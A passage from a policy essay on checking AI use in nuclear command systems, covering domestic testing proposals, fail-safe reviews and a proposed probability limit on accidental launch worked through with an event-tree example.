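Governments could also let observers check some human actions without revealing software. For example, observers might watch an exercise in which two officers must act before a training missile responds, which would support a promise about execution. Checking a promise about informing would require showing observers what the officers had read beforehand and how software had selected it, which is the material a government would least want to reveal.

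### Testing and reviews at home

Domestic checks can go deeper because the inspectors are allowed to see more. The risk assessment memo from the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, write common guidance. They would measure how often a model invents facts when given data like those it would handle in service, and stage attacks on the model and its operators together. The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would then apply the guidance. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, where officials decide on modernisation.

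This would involve AI specialists when officials approve requirements, before a contractor has built anything. It would also make STRATCOM both a user of the tools and one of their examiners. The memo justifies that role by the command's knowledge of operations. STRATCOM does have that knowledge, but it already calls AI integral to its mission, so it would be a poor sole judge of whether a tool is ready. Giving the AI office power to reject a tool would help.

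Fail-safe reviews can cover more than a ban limited to NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out new ones that take account of AI. Because the reviews include related systems, they could trace an intelligence summary from a conventional agency to a nuclear briefing, which such a ban would miss. The organisation doubts that human control means much when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when events move so fast that they need AI to keep up.

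Software can change many times between periodic reviews, so the latest review is always somewhat out of date. Each government would also review itself. Published summaries might reassure a rival a little, and exchanging methods would reveal few secrets, but a government that hid a dangerous system from its public could also leave it out of its summary.

### A limit on the probability of accidental launch

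Saltini and Pan suggest that states might agree on a limit for risk instead of arguing over which functions AI may perform. The risk of an accidental nuclear launch would have to stay below 1 in 10,000,000 a year, whatever mix of people, old computers and AI a state uses. They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. By 1986 American regulators had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Under this kind of rule, the regulator sets the required result and the operator chooses the method. The regulators illustrate this with a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it.

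To estimate the risk, engineers draw an event tree. They start with something going wrong and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins with an AI system inventing threat data. With made-up numbers, suppose this happens once a year. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 100, officers fail to catch it in the source data one time in 100, and a leader then launches one time in 1,000:

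1 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000,000 per year

This fault alone would use up the whole allowance. Suppose the officers' screens run on the same model as the backup system, so that they miss half of what it misses. The risk then rises to 1 in 200,000 a year, 50 times the limit. The government could remove AI from warning or add a separate check that stops more than 98 percent of the remaining errors. Either would satisfy the rule, so nobody would have to decide whether "early warning" belongs on a list of forbidden functions. The rule also wouldn't go out of date when a new kind of model appeared, and it would apply to a dangerous system that contained no AI.

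Accurate numbers for the tree are hard to find, and experience with whole command systems can't supply them. The nine nuclear-armed states have possessed nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without a known accidental launch. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is compatible with a risk as high as 0.6 percent a year for each state, about 60,000 times the proposed limit. Showing from experience alone that the risk is within the limit would take about 30 million combined years without an accidental launch.

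Reactor engineers avoid this wait by measuring how often individual parts fail. Many plants use similar pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. Engineers can do the same for some parts of a command system, such as computer chips and radio links. But nobody knows how often a president would launch on a convincing false warning, or how often a learned model would report an attack that isn't happening during a real crisis. Errors that an adversary is trying to cause also don't occur at a steady rate. If engineers guessed the failure rates of the three safeguards in the example and each guess was ten times too low, the true risk would be a thousand times their estimate.

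Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They note that the technique is poor at accounting for human and organisational failings, so reactor regulators have kept the older practice of layering independent safeguards. They also allow that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

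The limit would also leave out two dangers. It covers only the "never" half of the always/never requirement, so a state could meet it with weapons that often failed to launch when properly ordered. It would also not count a war that began because one side's AI tracked the other's missile launchers too well, since the launch would be deliberate.

An event tree is more dependable for comparing two designs than for certifying one. In the example, sharing a model made the system 50 times as dangerous, and that ratio is the same whether a leader would act on a false warning one time in 1,000 or one time in ten. Engineers could get much of the data for such a comparison from the tests that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, by counting how often officers and the backup system miss the same planted error. American and Chinese engineers could practise the method together on an invented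 command system, so that neither side would have to describe its own.
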